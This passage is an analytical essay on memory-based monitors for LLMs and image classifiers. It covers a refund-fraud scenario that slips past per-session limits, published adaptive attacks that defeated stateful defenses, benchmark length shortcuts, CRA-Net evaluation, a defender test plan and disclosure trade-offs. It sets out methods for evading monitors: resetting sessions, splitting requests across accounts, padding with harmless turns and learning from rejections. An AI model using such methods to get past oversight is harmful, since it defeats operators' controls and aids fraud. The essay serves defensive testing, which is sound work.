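Suppose an attacker wants refunds for parcels that did arrive. The attacker asks 30 ordinary questions and then requests €300. The questions may mislead the monitor, but the request still goes to staff because of its size. The attacker then asks for €40 and gets it. In a new chat, the running total resets to zero, but the account still shows the first refund. A second €40 refund goes through. A third would bring the month's total to €120, so staff have to approve it.

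The attacker has stolen €80 without triggering an alarm. With 50 accounts, the same method would bring in €4,000 over two or more days. The daily limit would slow the theft but not stop it. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose, which would make honest customers wait for staff. Connecting similar requests across accounts would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat and cause some false alarms.

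| Part of the design | Attack it addresses | Evidence for LLM monitors | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the agent's input | Differences between what the agent and the monitor remember | Untested | A shared summary can omit evidence |
| Checks on replies and actions | Harm that the user's messages don't reveal | Moderate for replies, limited for actions | Repeated attempts with new wording |
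| Three memories | Sudden, steady and slow attacks | Good for maxima within a text, very limited for the combination | Attacks that score like ordinary conversation |
| Staff approval while the record is missing | Restarts, whether forced or accidental | Untested | Someone may crash the monitor to cause delays |
| Random reviews | Attackers who have learned what the regular checks miss | Untested | Most short attacks escape, and the money has already gone |
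| Limits in the payment system | Any undetected request for a refund | Untested | Many small refunds through many accounts |

The refund limits also don't prevent fraudulent address changes. Someone who takes over a customer's account could redirect an expensive parcel with one ordinary request. The shop would need a separate rule, such as asking for confirmation through the customer's old contact details. A customer who tells a plausible lie about a missing parcel may never say anything suspicious, so the delivery company's records are more useful than a longer memory of the conversation.

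## How should a monitor's memory be tested?

Several monitors that guarded image classifiers by remembering past queries passed every test their designers thought of, but failed against attackers who studied them. Their history is useful to anyone testing an LLM monitor's memory.

### A precedent from image recognition

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the picture so slightly that a person would notice no difference. An attacker who can't look inside the classifier has to find the right changes by trial and error, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries. Each query looks harmless on its own, but a monitor that remembers earlier ones can detect the repetition.

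In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a monitor that stored each user's recent queries. It measured the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones, and if the distance was too small, the service could ban the account. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average, so an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to complete an attack on one image. The researchers also attacked their own monitor by rotating, brightening or otherwise disguising the queries, which weakened it but did not defeat it.

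*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared queries from all accounts, so attackers could no longer escape their query history by opening a new account. The monitor detected most attacks within two to six queries. Rejecting every query it detected cut the attacks' success rate to 0%. It also withstood the countermeasures its designers tried.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then tested these monitors against attackers who learned from rejections. Each rejection helps an attacker estimate how similar two queries can be before the monitor reacts, and so keep later queries just different enough to avoid another rejection. The table gives the range of success rates for six attacks on three image datasets. PIHA is a monitor similar to Blacklight.

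| Monitor | Standard attacks | Disguised queries | Attacks that learned from rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 0% | 0–33% | 38–100% |
| PIHA | 0–39% | 0–35% | 46–100% |

At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more against each monitor on every collection. The monitors still made attacks more expensive, but Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at no more than about $18 per picture.

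An attacker could defeat the 2019 monitor without any such learning. It could not flag an account before its 50th query, so an attacker could make about 50 queries from each new account without being flagged. When Feng and colleagues ran a version of one of the two original attacks that could also see the classifier's confidence in each label, it needed 861 queries, or 18 accounts. The most efficient newer attack needed only two accounts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 288 and 6,377, because some of the attacks now had an easier goal or received more information from the classifier. But they show that an efficient attack can need few accounts, even when resetting the monitor by switching accounts appears to require many.

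Simple repairs didn't help much. Making Blacklight's similarity check stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time. In a preliminary test on a text classifier, Blacklight reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but a version of the attack that learned from rejections succeeded 78% of the time, changing a fifth of the words on average.

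Both design teams had tested attackers who knew about the monitor, so including some adaptive attacks in a test isn't enough. The main adaptive method before 2023 was to disguise queries, and it didn't use the monitor's rejections, which any real attacker would see. The precedent is also limited because the attacks that defeated Blacklight exploited its measure of similarity. They didn't have to wait for it to clear its memory, which it does every day or two.

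### Later replies

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, responded with a monitor that links each query to its most similar predecessor and adds up the similarities along the chain. Many moderately similar queries can therefore raise an alarm even if no two are close enough to do so. Attacks that learned from rejections succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The new monitor needed about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, while the older ones needed about five. In one test, 20% of attacks succeeded, because some finished within ten queries, before the monitor had enough evidence. The monitor also clears its records every 24 hours. The researchers acknowledge this might help a long-running attack, but argue such an attack would not work.

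*AdvQDet* (2024) reports an even better result, with an attack success rate of 0% and detection after an average of three queries. Both replies relied heavily on an attack method devised for older monitors. That method adapts to the rejections it receives, but someone who starts from the new designs may find other weaknesses. New problems with Blacklight, for example, kept appearing years after its publication. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, showed that Blacklight's fast comparison only approximates the similarity it is meant to measure, so an attacker can send nearly identical images that the monitor fails to match. This attack required far less probing of the monitor than the 2023 method.

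The choice of harmless test cases also affects the results. Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of a large collection of unrelated images, but 32% of the frames from ordinary videos that Li, Zhang and colleagues sent it. Their own monitor flagged 0.2% of the frames. A test of an LLM monitor should likewise include people with innocent reasons to repeat themselves, such as a developer who keeps adjusting one prompt.

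### When length gives the answer away

A benchmark can also make a monitor look good for the wrong reason. CoSafe is a public collection of 1,800 conversations that researchers use to study multi-turn attacks. Mishra and colleagues noticed that all 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 of its other conversations have one. A program that only counts user turns can therefore separate the two groups perfectly. Many of the one-turn conversations also contain direct attacks, so they aren't harmless.

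They measure this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with ties counting as half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless conversations score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score harmless conversations higher than attacks.

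On the original CoSafe data, a simple monitor scored 0.9999. Mishra and colleagues then compared the same attacks with ordinary chats that also had three turns, and the score fell to 0.083. The monitor had been responding to topic changes, which were more common in the ordinary chats than in the attacks. DeepContext's evaluation had a milder form of the same problem because its attacks were typically longer than its harmless conversations.

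### CRA-Bench and its scorer

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to remove this shortcut. It contains 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user turns. Half are attacks, and half are harmless conversations on matching topics. The attacks split up a forbidden request, gradually wear down the LLM's refusals, or collect scattered facts about a person. A second version rewords the conversations, and a larger one adds two more types of attack.

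Their monitor calculates three signals at each turn:

- Drift is the distance between the conversation's original purpose and its current content, calculated from embeddings as 1 − cos(e₀, e_t).
- Accumulation measures how much sensitive information the LLM has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Extra details count for more as a profile nears completion.
- Compliance measures whether the LLM's refusals have become less frequent over recent turns.

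A weighted sum of the three did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60. One reason was another accidental clue in the data, which this time made detection worse. The harmless conversations about people used famous names such as Marie Curie. The software recognised these more easily than the invented names in the attacks, so the harmless conversations seemed to reveal more.

The learned scorer, CRA-Net, is a GRU like DeepContext, but its inputs are the three signals and a few other measurements instead of an embedding of the message. To discourage the GRU from relying on conversation length, training uses a helper network that predicts the length from the GRU's hidden state, and penalizes the GRU when the prediction is accurate. One version has a similar penalty for encoding the type of attack.

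| Test | CRA-Net's AUROC | AUROC with the attack-type penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Reworded conversations | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Reworded conversations, split requests only | 0.417 | 0.735 |
| Attack types left out of training, average of five | 0.628 | 0.647 |
| Attacks written by people | 0.919 | 0.929 |

The drop after rewording suggests that CRA-Net had partly memorised the benchmark's phrases. The attack-type penalty fixed much of this, but neither version performed well on unfamiliar types of attack. When training left out split requests, both versions ranked them worse than chance.

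The results provide little evidence about evasion. Mishra and colleagues describe three ways of altering the attacks (inserting harmless turns, rewording requests and obscuring names) but publish no results for them. The nearest substitute is an attack type that surrounds a harmful request with long harmless messages. CRA-Net scored 0.974 on this type after training on examples of it, but only 0.636 after training without them. CRA-Net therefore did poorly on unfamiliar padding, even though nobody had designed the padding to defeat it.

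CRA-Net was trained only on artificial conversations, then tested on CoSafe's 750 human-written gradual attacks and 222 ordinary chats of the same length. Its AUROC of 0.919 is encouraging, but at the alarm threshold carried over from the artificial data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. Catching 90% would have meant flagging 16% of the harmless chats. The ranking of conversations transferred much better than the threshold, and an operator needs both. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different sources, so CRA-Net may have partly learned to tell the sources apart. With only three turns per conversation, the test hardly involves memory.

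The paper's recommended setting also calls for caution. At a threshold of 0.492, the version with the attack-type penalty reportedly catches every attack in the larger benchmark without flagging any of 1,000 ordinary chats, but at 0.476 it flags all 1,000. A monitor this sensitive to a change of 0.016 could easily fail when its users change. The paper also lists 90% recall at the lower threshold. Raising a threshold can't catch more of the same attacks, so the 90% and 100% recall figures can't both describe the same test.

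### A test plan for defenders

A better test of memory would keep the harmful requests the same and change only what surrounds them. Martin and Roger did part of this by placing the same harmful actions in transcripts of different lengths. Defenders should vary three things separately.

**The gap between related requests.** Moving related requests further apart usually adds harmless turns, which makes it hard to tell fading from dilution. Testers can keep the total number of harmless turns constant by moving some from before the first request into the gaps. If the monitor forgets by clock time, tests should also include gaps of hours or days.

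One set of tests varies the **amount of harmless activity** by adding extra turns before the first request, which leaves the gaps between requests unchanged. If the monitor reviews whole sessions afterwards, another set can add the extra turns after the last request.

Testers can shorten the history, restart the monitor, open a new session or switch accounts at different stages of the attack. They should also check whether the monitored LLM can still complete the harmful task, because it may have lost the earlier turns too.

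Testers should pair every attack with a harmless conversation that has the same length, topic and reset. Before trusting the results, they should score the conversations by length alone. If the AUROC is far from 0.5, length helps distinguish attacks from harmless conversations, a flaw the benchmark shares with CoSafe. They should also run the monitor without memory to measure how much the memory contributes.

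Testers should set the alarm threshold on separate data and keep it fixed during the main test. They should report recall, time to detection and the share of harmless sessions with at least one false alarm. The share of sessions matters because even a tiny false-alarm rate per turn adds up over a long session. Time to detection is most useful as the number of harmful requests completed before the alarm, because counting harmless turns as well would make a monitor look slow.

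Some testers should know exactly how the memory works and search for harmless text that weakens it. Brown's team gave its testers this kind of access for two months. A second group could be limited to what a customer sees, including refusals and bans. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the monitor depends on secrecy. Both groups should report how success rises with the number of attempts. After each repair, they should search for new attacks, because replaying old ones mostly checks whether the repair fits those attacks.

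### Reading the results

The numbers below are invented. Every attack contains the same five harmful requests, and each test uses 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions. The basic test has 40 harmless turns, with two between each pair of harmful requests. A missed attack counts as five completed requests.

| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Average harmful requests completed |
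|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 88% | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Ten harmless turns in each gap, same total | 85% | 2.0% | 3.0 |
| 400 harmless turns, same gaps | 55% | 0.5% | 3.9 |
| 400 harmless turns, lower threshold | 70% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| New session after the second harmful request | 45% | 2.0% | 3.9 |
| Harmless turns chosen by testers who know the memory rule | 30% | 2.0% | 4.4 |
| Basic test without memory | 42% | 2.0% | 3.7 |

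Wider gaps made little difference. With 200 attacks per test, chance could easily explain a drop of three percentage points, so the results show no clear sign of fading over gaps of this size.

Adding harmless activity reduced detection much more, but false alarms also fell, which means the monitor had become less likely to flag any session. Lowering the threshold to restore the 2% false alarm rate recovered 15 of the 33 lost points. The other 18 are a better estimate of how much the extra text weakened the monitor's ability to distinguish attacks from harmless use. An operator could set different thresholds for short and long sessions, but that 18-point loss would remain.

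After a new session began, the monitor did barely better than it would have without memory. It was also slightly slower, because it had to gather its evidence again. Carrying a record across sessions would probably help more here than improving the memory within a session.

The most worrying result is the 30% catch rate against informed testers, because the monitor would have caught more attacks with no memory at all. Besides making it forget, the chosen harmless turns must have made it rate the user as safer than a new one, much as successful connections earned credit for scanners. The operator should run a memoryless check alongside the monitor while looking for a fix.

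### How much should defenders publish?

Publishing a monitor's design helps others, including attackers, find its weaknesses. Chen, Carlini and Wagner released the code for both their monitor and their attacks. Feng and colleagues defended publishing their stronger attacks, arguing that developers need to know how robust a monitor is before relying on it. They also noted that attackers had already used similar methods on real systems. The 2024 replies support their case, since both teams used the published attack to test better defenses. Published details also let readers notice problems such as the conflicting recall figures for CRA-Net.

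Secrecy would not have prevented the 2023 attacks either. They worked without knowledge of which monitor the service used, or whether it used one, because the rejections revealed enough. So a provider that hides its monitor's design but shows users an immediate refusal may be hiding the less important information. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the ban. But the attacker gets answers to those extra queries.

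There is also a good case for withholding passages that reliably hide harm from a monitor in daily use until the provider has fixed the problem, because until then they mostly help attackers. A general finding that long harmless passages weaken a monitor, by contrast, helps defenders choose what to test. Mishra and colleagues propose that a monitor explain its interventions without revealing thresholds or the definitions of its signals, but they leave open how much users should learn compared with the operator's staff. Too little explanation would make it hard for a wrongly flagged user to appeal.

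Some parts of a forgetting rule have to be public, because customers have a legitimate interest in knowing how long a provider keeps their conversations. An attacker can use the same information to work out how long to wait. A provider should therefore test its monitor on the assumption that attackers know the retention period.

Lee and colleagues publish their monitor's method and keep only its random values secret. LLM providers could similarly publish the kind of memory they use, the test design, the error rates and a general description of each failure. They could withhold current thresholds and working attack texts from the public but share them with independent testers. Setting a date for releasing more detail would keep the delay from becoming permanent, although a provider may need to postpone the release if a repair fails.
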